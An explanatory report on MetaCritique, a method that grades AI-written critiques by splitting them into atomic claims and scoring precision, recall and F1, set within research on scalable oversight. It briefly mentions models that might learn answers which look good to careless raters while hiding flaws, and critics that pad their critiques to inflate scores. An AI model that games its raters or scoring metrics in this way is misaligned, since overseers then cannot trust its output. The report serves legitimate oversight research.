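# MetaCritique: scoring the quality of AI-written critiques

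## Why AI-written critiques need to be checked

MetaCritique is a method for grading critiques, which are written comments that point out errors in an answer and suggest improvements. The answers come from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the critiques may come from people or other models. MetaCritique splits a critique into small claims, checks how many are true and how much of a reference critique they cover, and combines the two results into one score. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The paper's six authors worked at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, New York University and the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR). They released it in January 2024, and it appeared later that year in the Findings of the Association for Computational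 Linguistics, a companion to the proceedings of the association's annual conference.

### The oversight problem

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how, as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the people rating its answers to spot. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned that if people rate answers carelessly, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but contain systematic flaws.

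Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of the limited time people have for oversight, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

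One proposal is to give the human evaluator an AI critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique. The proposal assumes, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, that judging the critique is easier than judging the original answer. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to verify once someone has pointed it out than to find. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments on people and AI systems that support a related hypothesis, that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the answer.

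AI-written critiques need to be checked because they can make false claims and miss real faults, as a small programming task shows. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only if they are in a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path begins with the text "/safedir". But the path of a folder named "/safedir_private" begins with the same text, so the function would open files there too. A critique of this function might make only one comment, that it opens files without specifying a mode. That comment would be false, because the code specifies read mode, and the critique would miss the security hole. A programmer who trusted it would look for a problem with the mode and leave the security hole in place.

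The imaginary critique resembles a real one. OpenAI gave this task to CriticGPT, a critic it built on GPT-4, and CriticGPT found the hole. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print the full critique, which also warns against opening files "without a specific mode", and they note that CriticGPT overstated the problems other than the hole. They also print a critique of a short encryption program and say that at least one of its comments describes a bug that is not there, but they do not mark which. Readers who know little about cryptography need a critic most, and they would have a hard time working out which comment is wrong.

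### Two early experiments with AI critics

OpenAI was testing AI critics before it released ChatGPT. In a 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in the video game Minecraft, and the critique identified the error. The researchers then asked paid labelers to write as many critiques as they could of summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. They edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

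Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. On summaries that the model had written, they found something to criticize 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labelers without help, and they gave the summaries lower ratings. The larger count is weak evidence by itself, because people who see a list of plausible complaints may accept bad ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some labelers to write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and to describe that flaw. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27% of the time, each give or take about five percentage points. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the critiques, and accepted as valid 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unassisted ones.

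So lower standards mostly don't explain the extra flaws. But more than a quarter of the critiques in each group failed the check, so it is risky to treat human critiques as the truth. The 71% also covers only the critiques that labelers chose to submit after discarding some of the model's suggestions. When Saunders and colleagues asked people directly whether critiques were helpful, the model's did better than those of models without the special training but much worse than human ones. The models could also sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, which suggests that their critiques leave out some of what they detect. The researchers found no clear trend of this gap between detecting and describing flaws closing in larger models.

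Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded the bugs, and rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. For comparison, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per critique.

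Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. Contractors who corrected a CriticGPT draft produced better critiques than contractors working alone in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers also ran the critic on training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6% of the time. However, the critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the working program out of two attempts at a hard competition problem.

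The rating form that McAleese and colleagues used matters as much to the history of MetaCritique as their results do. Raters saw four critiques side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each critique mentioned the known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a fake problem. The researchers separated these questions because a critique with one important finding and one false claim may be more useful than a critique with two accurate quibbles, and a single rating hides the difference. They also found a tradeoff, since critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They compared this to precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Precision is higher when more of the critic's claims are true, and recall is higher when it catches more of the real bugs.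 The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

Two raters who compared the same pair of critiques also often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to look for. This supports grading critiques against a reference, and the evidence comes from human raters, with no AI grader involved.

### AI critics at work

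Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the code in the 2024 study was short snippets. AI critics have since come into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which builds on CriticGPT but can search a whole code base and run programs. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI, and as of October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

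Its designers put precision before recall, on the grounds that programmers will ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want comments that maximize this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As a made-up example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour of work, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false comment wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average. A comment with a 15% chance takes more time than it saves on average, even though it would sometimes catch a real bug.

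When the reviewer comments on code inside OpenAI, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. This is good evidence that people find the comments useful, but weaker evidence that the comments are right. Authors can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer did not mention. Trębacz and colleagues ran a separate test on issues that people had already confirmed, but they acknowledge that it cannot show whether a new finding is correct. They also call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

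How much this counts as scalable oversight is open to dispute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, states that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. That is hard to square with OpenAI's reviewer, unless one keeps the term for more elaborate schemes such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Having a critic does not seem to make the volume of work manageable either. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company where AI writes code faster than people can review it. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up. (Overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI review, so the survey does not show that it is useless.)

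People may also get worse at catching a critic's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented in January 2026, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. According to the abstract, the good results were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things that the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Grading critiques before MetaCritique

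Before 2024, researchers mostly relied on people to judge the quality of critiques. Sun and colleagues object that this is expensive and subjective, and the disagreements among OpenAI's raters support this objection. The main alternative was to have a strong language model score the critiques. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Shepherd*. They trained a small critic model, also called Shepherd, at Meta and compared it with three other models by having human raters and GPT-4 score every critique from 1 to 7 under the same instructions.

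On this scale, a critique's score depends first on its verdict. A critique that calls a wrong answer right, or a right answer wrong, gets a 2, and a vague one gets a 3. Scores of 4 and above require a correct verdict, and a 7 also requires the critique to highlight the most important errors and give very actionable suggestions. The scale doesn't deduct points for false claims in a critique whose verdict is correct, so a critique that found the main error and invented two others could still earn a 7.

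GPT-4 gave critiques from a model named Alpaca an average score of 4.69, which would mean that most of them had judged the answer correctly. Human raters gave them an average of 2.91. The human scores seem more accurate, since Alpaca tended to praise whatever it read, including an answer that listed the stock market among risk-free investments. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the human raters saw the competing critiques together and GPT-4 saw them one at a time. But Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 rewarded generic suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty. In one case, only Shepherd noticed the error in an answer, but GPT-4 apparently lacked the relevant knowledge and gave Shepherd a low score and the other critics high ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more reliable when it chose between two critiques than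 when it scored one.

Human raters also had trouble checking facts. One answer attributed the body odor of old people to nonenal, and a critique said the compound was actually nonanal. Wang and colleagues looked it up and found one study that linked the odor to nonenal and another that failed to detect nonenal but did find more nonanal. Even an expert with a search engine might find that critique hard to score.

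Sun and colleagues identify three obstacles to grading critiques automatically. The first is quantification, the need for specific criteria that give a rating a definite meaning. The second is reliability, the need for a transparent calculation that makes scores comparable. If GPT-4 gives a critique a 5 without explanation, the score doesn't show which comments raised or lowered it. The third is intricacy, the complex relations a grader has to consider, because it must understand the question and the answer before it can tell whether a comment on them is true. MetaCritique addresses these obstacles by checking each claim separately and giving a written explanation for each check.

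MetaCritique is presented as a tool for people who build language models. Developers already use critiques to train models, evaluate them and refine their answers, so they need to know which critiques are good. The paper does not claim to contribute to scalable oversight, but a human supervisor who depends on an AI critic has the same need. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make that connection in *CriticEval*, a benchmark for AI critics that lists MetaCritique as concurrent work. They consider the ability to critique crucial for scalable oversight, and they include evaluating critiques among the skills that such oversight requires. Few researchers had studied that last skill even two years later, when Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observed in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that AI systems routinely assess other systems but rarely have their own judgments checked.

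## How MetaCritique computes a score

MetaCritique takes as input a question, a model's answer to it, and a critique of that answer, which Sun and colleagues call the hypothesis critique. GPT-4 produces everything else used in the calculation.

### The three steps

First, GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the model's answer. People could write both, but that would take a lot of work. GPT-4 sees the question and the model's answer when it writes the critique, but not the reference answer, so the two references can disagree about whether the model's answer is right.

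In the second step, GPT-4 splits the hypothesis critique and the reference critique into atomic information units (AIUs). An AIU is the smallest unit that conveys information by itself, in practice a short sentence. Sun and colleagues give GPT-4 four worked examples. One is a critique of an answer that recommended dusting bread with flour to sweeten it. The critique becomes four AIUs: the answer goes against the common-sense fact that flour is not sweet, flour would not sweeten the bread, the correct answer is powdered sugar, and sugar is sweet. Information has no natural unit, so MetaCritique uses the number of AIUs to approximate how much a critique says.

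In the third step, GPT-4 writes a rationale for each AIU, then labels it true or false. The precision and recall labels are based on different evidence.

To measure precision, GPT-4 labels each AIU in the hypothesis critique as true or false, one at a time, given the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. Its instructions are to treat the question as always correct, the reference answer as better than the model's but possibly flawed, and the model's answer as the least reliable text.

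For recall, GPT-4 receives the hypothesis critique and one AIU from the reference critique, and decides whether the hypothesis critique states or logically implies the AIU. In one worked example, the criticism that a summary lacks details such as the victim's age counts as implying that an accurate summary would give the age. GPT-4 does not receive the question or either answer, so it cannot check whether the AIU is true. If the reference critique contains a mistake, a hypothesis critique loses recall for not repeating it.

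The labels (which were right 85% to 89% of the time in the paper's tests) go into three formulas:

- Precision: P = true AIUs in the hypothesis critique ÷ all AIUs in the hypothesis critique
- Recall: R = AIUs in the reference critique that the hypothesis critique states or implies ÷ all AIUs in the reference critique
- F1 score: F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision alone would favor critics that make few claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes the same weakness in methods that grade the factual accuracy of long texts, where a shorter text can score higher because it makes fewer claims. Recall counteracts this. The F1 score combines precision and recall as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. A critique with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 score of 0.18.

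### The Kevin and Nick example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a fill-in-the-blank question. In it, Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because someone "is an injured athlete in bed", and the model must choose which man that is. The model chose Kevin, but then explained that Kevin is uninjured and Nick is in bed with an injury, which supports choosing Nick, GPT-4's reference answer.

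The hypothesis critique came from Vicuna-33B, an openly available language model. It calls the answer correct but asks for a clearer justification. GPT-4 split it into seven AIUs, shortened slightly here:

| AIU from the hypothesis critique | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct. | False |
| The justification is not clear. | True |
| The justification could be improved. | True |
| The justification should focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured. | False |
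| Kevin can perform various activities. | True |
| Nick is injured and confined to bed. | True |
| The model should explain itself more concisely and clearly. | True |

Five of the seven are true, so precision is 5/7, or about 0.71. The reference critique calls the answer wrong, and GPT-4 split it into five AIUs:

| AIU from the reference critique | Does the hypothesis critique state or imply it? |
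|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect. | False |
| The correct answer is Nick. | False |
| The question implies that the person in bed is less physically versatile. | True |
| The model seems to have misunderstood the context. | False |
| The model should interpret the question correctly before answering. | True |

Recall is therefore 2/5, and the overall grade is

F1 = 2 × (5/7 × 2/5) ÷ (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 ≈ 0.51

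Both diagrams of this example in the published paper give the F1 score as 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2 in the paper's formula. The error does not seem to affect the paper's results, because Sun and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.71 for one critic, and no critique could score above 0.5 without the factor of 2.

The last label in the second table is also doubtful. The hypothesis critique calls the answer correct and objects only to the explanation, so it hardly implies that the model misread the question. If that label were false, recall would fall to 1/5 and the F1 score to 5/16, or about 0.31. The rationales should help people catch such errors, but the paper prints one only for the first AIU in each list.

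Grading this critique takes sixteen requests to GPT-4: two for the references, two for splitting the critiques, and twelve for the labels. Another critique of the same answer would need fewer, because the references and the reference AIUs can be reused.

### How finely to split a critique

Grading a text piece by piece predates MetaCritique and comes from research on summaries and fact-checking. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) trace it to the Pyramid method of 2004, which compared summaries by their "summarization content units". A later example, FActScore (2023), splits a text into atomic facts and calculates the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia.

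Nobody has settled what makes a fact atomic. Schmidt and colleagues note that a sentence describing a dog as brown and very tall could contain one fact or two. They wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts, but people and language models that followed them still often differed in how finely they split the text.

The way a text is split into claims affects its score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split the same biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people each, into claims using several methods. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and the finest produced 42.3. The biographies' FActScore also changed with the method. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to affect the splitting more than the wording of the instruction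 did.

MetaCritique always uses the same four worked examples, so it should treat different critiques fairly consistently. But its scores may not be comparable with scores obtained using a different splitting prompt. Wanner and colleagues studied only biographies, and the effect on critiques could be larger or smaller.

The precision of the Kevin and Nick critique could range from 0.60 to 0.75, depending on how it is divided into AIUs. Three of its true AIUs make nearly the same complaint, that the explanation should be clearer. Merging them would reduce precision from 5/7 to 3/5. The fourth AIU, which GPT-4 labeled false, includes the true claim that Kevin is uninjured. Making that claim a separate AIU would instead raise precision to 6/8.

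Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy, again on biographies. Their method separates a core fact from details such as its date, scores each part, and counts repeated parts only once. With their main model, the scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average. The difference was 0.085 when repeated parts counted every time, and 0.092 when each claim was scored as a whole. The last comparison somewhat favors splitting claims into small parts, because the human scores were also based on atomic facts. Counting repeated parts only once helped only slightly, but it would be easy to add to MetaCritique.

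### Equal weighting and padding

MetaCritique gives every AIU in a critique the same weight. The most harmful claim in the Vicuna critique is that the answer is correct, because a reader who believed it would accept a wrong answer. But this claim lowers precision by the same amount as the questionable advice about what the justification should focus on. More than two thirds of the critique's claims count as true.

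The table below shows how this affects the overall grade. The first row is the paper's example, and the others are invented alternatives, calculated for this report with the same formula and reference critique.

| Critique | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, which calls the wrong answer correct | 5/7 | 2/5 | 20/39 ≈ 0.51 |
| "The answer is incorrect. The correct answer is Nick." | 1 | 2/5 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
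| "The answer is incorrect." | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| The original plus seven true but trivial claims | 12/14 | 2/5 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |

The two-claim critique gives the right verdict and the right answer. If GPT-4 credits it with the two matching reference AIUs, it scores only slightly higher than the critique that misleads the reader.

The one-claim critique scores much lower than the misleading one. Its single claim, that the answer is incorrect, matches one reference AIU. A person who saw the question would know that if Kevin is wrong, the answer must be Nick. But GPT-4 judges recall without the question, so it cannot draw that conclusion. The seven-point Shepherd scale, which puts the verdict first, would reverse the ranking of these two critiques.

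The last row shows the effect of padding. Suppose the Vicuna critique also made seven trivial observations, such as that the question has two options and that the answer is in English. It would be no more useful, but its F1 score would rise from 0.51 to 0.55, closing more than half of the gap to the two-claim critique. GPT-4 is instructed to split critiques into "check-worthy" claims, which might remove some padding, but one of the worked examples in its instructions keeps the claim that sugar is sweet.

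Recall limits how much a critic can gain by padding. If the padding matches nothing in the reference critique, recall stays at 2/5, and even perfect precision would give an F1 score of only 4/7. In general, a critique with recall R cannot score above 2R / (1 + R). The gain can still matter when developers use the scores for training, and researchers have since observed padding in critics trained on similar scores.

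Length affects precision even when nobody is trying to exploit the formula. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, critiques by people averaged 3.31 AIUs and critiques by language models averaged 8.10. One false claim therefore lowers the precision of a typical human critique by about 30 percentage points, but lowers a typical model critique's by only about 12.

With equal weights, the grader doesn't have to decide how important each claim is, and anyone can recalculate the score from the labels. The reference critique also provides some weighting indirectly, because an important fault may take up several of its AIUs. In the Kevin and Nick example, three of the five reference AIUs concern the model's wrong choice or the misunderstanding behind it, and the Vicuna critique missed all three. But this weighting depends on how many sentences GPT-4 writes about each fault, which is a poor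 measure of importance.

### Schemes that weigh or separate faults

One alternative is to give more serious errors larger penalties. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, do this in MultiCritique, a method for producing data to train critics. Four language models each write a critique as a list of units. Every unit identifies one flaw in the answer, with its location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it falls under and its severity. GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and puts each unit into one of seven categories, which have penalties set by human annotators:

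| GPT-4's finding about the unit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| It is accurate and helpful. | 0 |
| It misjudges how severe the flaw is. | 1 |
| Its suggestion is reasonable but would not help. | 1 |
| It puts the flaw under the wrong criterion. | 2 |
| It describes the flaw inaccurately. | 4 |
| Its suggestion is unreasonable or would introduce an error. | 4 |
| It criticizes something that has no flaw. | 5 |

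MetaCritique adds up the penalties, and a higher total means a worse critique. Accurate remarks add zero, so a critic cannot offset an error by including more of them. An invented flaw adds 5 points whether the critique contains two other units or twenty.

But the total does not penalize omissions, so a critique with no units would get a perfect score of 0. The scheme also has no direct penalty for the worst claim in the Vicuna critique, "the answer is correct," because each unit must describe a flaw and that claim does not.

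Lan and colleagues add a check that partly makes up for this. They pair critiques of the same answer if the critiques' totals differ by more than 5, and have four small models revise the answer using each critique. They keep a pair only if the critique with the lower total leads to better revisions on average. A critique that missed the main fault would probably do badly on this test. Training on the remaining pairs raised their critic's score by 6.3 percentage points on CriticEval and by 0.51 on another benchmark. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they are weak evidence for the particular penalties.

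Another option is to rate different qualities separately. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of texts that argue for a position on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities including centrality, strength and correctness. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how much the critique damages the position. Correctness, the closest equivalent of MetaCritique's precision, is roughly the share of the critique that is true, with more weight on the claims that matter most to the critique.

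Under the rating instructions, a very bad critique can have perfect correctness, for example if it makes only irrelevant points. Conversely, adding a false claim to a good critique usually lowers its correctness but not its strength. Raters also score "dead weight", the share of the critique that contributes nothing to its argument, which would expose much of the padding that MetaCritique rewards. For the overall score, raters start from strength times centrality and adjust for errors, clarity and irrelevant material.

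One critique in the dataset objects to the claim that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, spares voters from thinking strategically. Four raters gave the critique between 0.96 and 1 for correctness but 0.27 to 0.35 overall, mainly because much of the case for approval voting doesn't depend on that claim. The Vicuna critique would probably also score much higher for correctness than for strength, since it doesn't challenge the model's wrong choice.

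Raters took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text and critique, and they sometimes disagreed considerably about strength. Their strength scores for a critique of the view that poverty does not restrict freedom ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. Cooper and colleagues also found strength so hard to separate from centrality that they use only the product of the two when they test AI judges. The raters spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing a test set of 52 critiques, and resolved most of their large disagreements.

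## How the scores were tested and what they showed

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique mainly by asking people to do the labeling that GPT-4 normally does and comparing the resulting scores. They also checked whether critiques with higher scores led to better revised answers.

### The test set

The test set has 100 questions, each with an answer from a language model. The questions come from the data behind Shepherd, the critic that Wang and colleagues trained, and span 16 public datasets. They cover question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The researchers left out tasks such as writing code, where finding errors takes special tools. Every answer contains a flaw, so the tests can't show how well MetaCritique grades critiques of correct answers, where the main risk is a false alarm.

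Each answer has three critiques. One is a human critique from the Shepherd data, and the other two come from models picked at random from a pool of GPT-3.5 and seven open models. That gives 100 human critiques and 200 model critiques. GPT-4 also wrote 100 reference critiques, which averaged 7.02 AIUs, nearly as many as the model critiques and more than twice as many as the human ones.

Two postgraduate students then did GPT-4's last step themselves, labeling the AIUs true or false. A third reviewed their work and settled discrepancies. The task required about 4,000 labels, because each reference AIU needs a separate recall label for every critique of the same answer. The precision, recall and F1 scores calculated from these human labels are called gold scores.

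### GPT-4's references and labels

The first experiment checked the material GPT-4 prepares. Two postgraduates rated it from 1 to 7 and could search online for help. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56. The lists of AIUs averaged 6.57 to 6.79, depending on the kind of critique.

These ratings are high, but an average can hide a few bad reference answers. If 92 reference answers earned a 7 and eight earned a 1, the average would still be 6.52. One wrong reference answer can distort many scores, since GPT-4 uses it to check every claim in every critique of the same answer.

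The second experiment measured how often various models gave the same label as the postgraduates. For comparison, a postgraduate who had not worked on the gold labels also labeled 100 randomly chosen AIUs. The last row of this table is not in the paper but follows from its gold scores.

| Source of the labels | Precision, human critiques | Precision, model critiques | Recall, human critiques | Recall, model critiques |
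|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Another postgraduate | 90% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Always giving the more common label | 87.6% | 71.9% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the additional person. The human sample is too small to say which was better.

The first column gives little evidence that GPT-4 can spot the false claims people make. People made so few false claims that a grader could be right 87.6% of the time by calling everything true, and GPT-4 beat that by only five labels out of 331. The other columns give much better evidence. About 28% of the claims in model critiques were false, and GPT-4 did 16 points better than a grader that called them all true. On recall, its advantage was more than 30 points.

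GPT-4's accuracy on precision fell to 86.4% on human critiques and 81.5% on model critiques when it had to write the reference answer and judge the claim in one step. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference answer should be written first. But some of the difference may arise because the human labelers used the same reference answers that GPT-4 was given when the steps were separate. A mistake in one of those answers could mislead both GPT-4 and the labelers and count as agreement.

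### Agreement with the gold scores

The third experiment compared whole scores instead of single labels. It used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The main baseline was the single 1-to-7 rating by GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues had used.

| Method | Correlation with gold F1, human critiques | Correlation with gold F1, model critiques |
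|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.841 | 0.886 |
| MetaCritique recall alone | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| MetaCritique precision alone | 0.355 | 0.667 |
| MetaCritique F1, with open models giving the labels | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| Single GPT-4 rating | 0.508 | 0.390 |

Two other measures of correlation, which use only the order of the scores, gave similar results. On human critiques, recall alone did as well as the F1 score. Sun and colleagues suggest that precision did badly there because people make few factual mistakes, so most of their precision scores are close together.

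The large gap between MetaCritique and the single rating is hard to interpret because the gold scores are not an independent measure of quality. They use the same formula, GPT-4 references and AIUs as MetaCritique, and differ only in that postgraduates labeled the AIUs instead of GPT-4. If GPT-4 had given every AIU the same label as the postgraduates, the correlation would have been 1, even if the F1 score were a bad way to grade critiques. The experiment therefore tests GPT-4's labeling, but not whether people who judged the critiques in their own way would agree with the F1 score.

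The single rating was at a disadvantage because it was compared with scores from a formula that GPT-4 was not using. A rater who gives the most weight to the verdict would prefer the one-claim critique of the Kevin and Nick answer to the Vicuna critique. If the human labels were the same as GPT-4's, that sensible choice would be a mistake according to the gold scores.

The results with open models were similar. Labels from two versions of WizardLM were right only 72% to 80% of the time, but the F1 scores computed from them still matched the gold scores much better than GPT-4's single ratings did. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that their framework is more effective than simple scoring by GPT-4. The same result would be likely if much of the correlation came from the formula that the F1 scores share with the gold scores. Separating the two explanations would require human ratings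 that don't depend on the formula, like those Lan and colleagues collected for CriticEval.

In the fourth experiment, each method had to pick the better of the two model critiques of the same answer, meaning the one with the higher gold F1 score. MetaCritique's F1 score was higher for the better critique in 77% of pairs. GPT-4 picked the better critique in 55% of pairs when it compared the two directly, and in 33% when it rated them separately. Random guessing would get 50%, and the separate ratings probably fell below that because whole-number ratings often tie.

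Despite the correlation of 0.886, MetaCritique failed to pick the better critique in 23% of pairs, even against a standard built from its own formula. Some of these pairs were presumably close, and a second person's labels would have changed the order of some. But a developer who uses the scores to choose individual training examples should expect more errors than one who averages them over many critiques.

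### Do better critiques lead to better answers?

The fifth experiment comes closer to an independent test. For each pair of model critiques, GPT-4 revised the original answer once with each critique. Human judges and GPT-4 then separately compared the two revisions. If a scoring method can identify the more useful critique, the revision based on the critique it scores higher should usually win. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for that revision.

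| How the better critique was chosen | Human judges (win / tie / loss) | GPT-4 as judge (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 51 / 22 / 27 | 48 / 22 / 30 |
| MetaCritique precision alone | 49 / 22 / 29 | 46 / 23 / 31 |
| MetaCritique recall alone | 47 / 24 / 29 | 42 / 26 / 32 |
| GPT-4 comparing the two critiques | 29 / 21 / 50 | 44 / 23 / 33 |
| Single GPT-4 rating | 24 / 29 / 47 | 44 / 27 / 29 |

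Winning 51 of 100 pairs and losing 27 is unlikely to be luck. This is the paper's best evidence that the F1 score measures something useful, but it is weak evidence for combining precision and recall, because precision alone did almost as well.

The comparison with the other GPT-4 methods depends heavily on who judged the revisions. The critique with the higher single rating usually led to the worse revision according to human judges, but to the better one according to GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage of MetaCritique's F1 score over the single rating nearly disappears. GPT-4 may have favored the same qualities in the revisions as in the critiques, but that wouldn't explain why human judges found its choices worse than random ones. Sun and colleagues don't explain this either.

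The experiment also doesn't test how well GPT-4 revises the answers without a critique. GPT-4 could write good reference answers to these questions by itself, so it may have been able to fix many of the flawed answers regardless of the critique. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training AI graders with critiques from people, deals with part of this problem. It notes that scores based on a reference don't fully capture whether a critique can be acted on. It adds a revision test on mathematics, programming and difficult general requests, and compares the results with the same model's direct answers. But the full procedure also samples several answers and selects among them, so an improvement can't be attributed to the critiques alone.

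In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a problem and a proposed solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. *RealCritic* scores the critique only by whether the corrected solution has the right final answer. The benchmark has 2,093 problems from five mathematics datasets and three sets of multiple-choice questions. About half of the proposed solutions are already correct, so a critic that never changed anything would score about 50%.

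That balance lets the test detect critiques that spoil correct solutions, which MetaCritique's test set could not do. The six models that Tang and colleagues tested averaged between 55.1% (GPT-4o) and 65.6% (o1-mini) when they critiqued other models' solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, all six scored below 50% and spoiled more solutions than they repaired.

Tang and colleagues also had people check CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that grades a critique by whether it correctly calls the solution right or wrong. The evaluators considered 30.1% of the critiques low quality, yet 86% of these had the correct verdict, compared with 79% of the high-quality ones. This supports MetaCritique's approach of also evaluating a critique's other claims.

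RealCritic and MetaCritique would probably rank the critiques in the Kevin and Nick example differently. Under RealCritic, a critic that wrote only "The answer is incorrect" would almost certainly choose Nick in its correction and get full credit, while a critic that endorsed Kevin would get none. RealCritic's ranking seems better here because it reflects what a reader would do with the critique.

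But a correct final answer doesn't prove that the critique was any good, because the model can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage this, but a model that is better at mathematics will still have an advantage over an equally good critic. The method also requires a known correct answer, so it is useful for comparing critics on a benchmark but much less useful when people need a critic because nobody knows the answer.

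A critique's usefulness also depends on the reviser that receives it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied this with writing tasks, which have no single correct answer. When they kept the reviser the same and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, an AI judge gave the critiques higher marks, but the revisions improved little on average. They then kept the critiques the same and used a larger reviser, which followed the critiques more closely and improved the writing more.

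A critique can score well on its own and still not help a particular reader. Kim and colleagues didn't use MetaCritique to score quality, and AI judges supplied their other measurements too, so their result may not apply exactly to MetaCritique. Still, it suggests that MetaCritique's refinement results apply to revisions by GPT-4 and might differ if a weaker model or a person did the revising.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues have a judge read the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. They used this score to train a critic with 8 billion parameters, which led to better results than a critic with 120 billion parameters without this training. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a simpler reward that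 combines the accuracy of the critic's verdict with the success of the revision.

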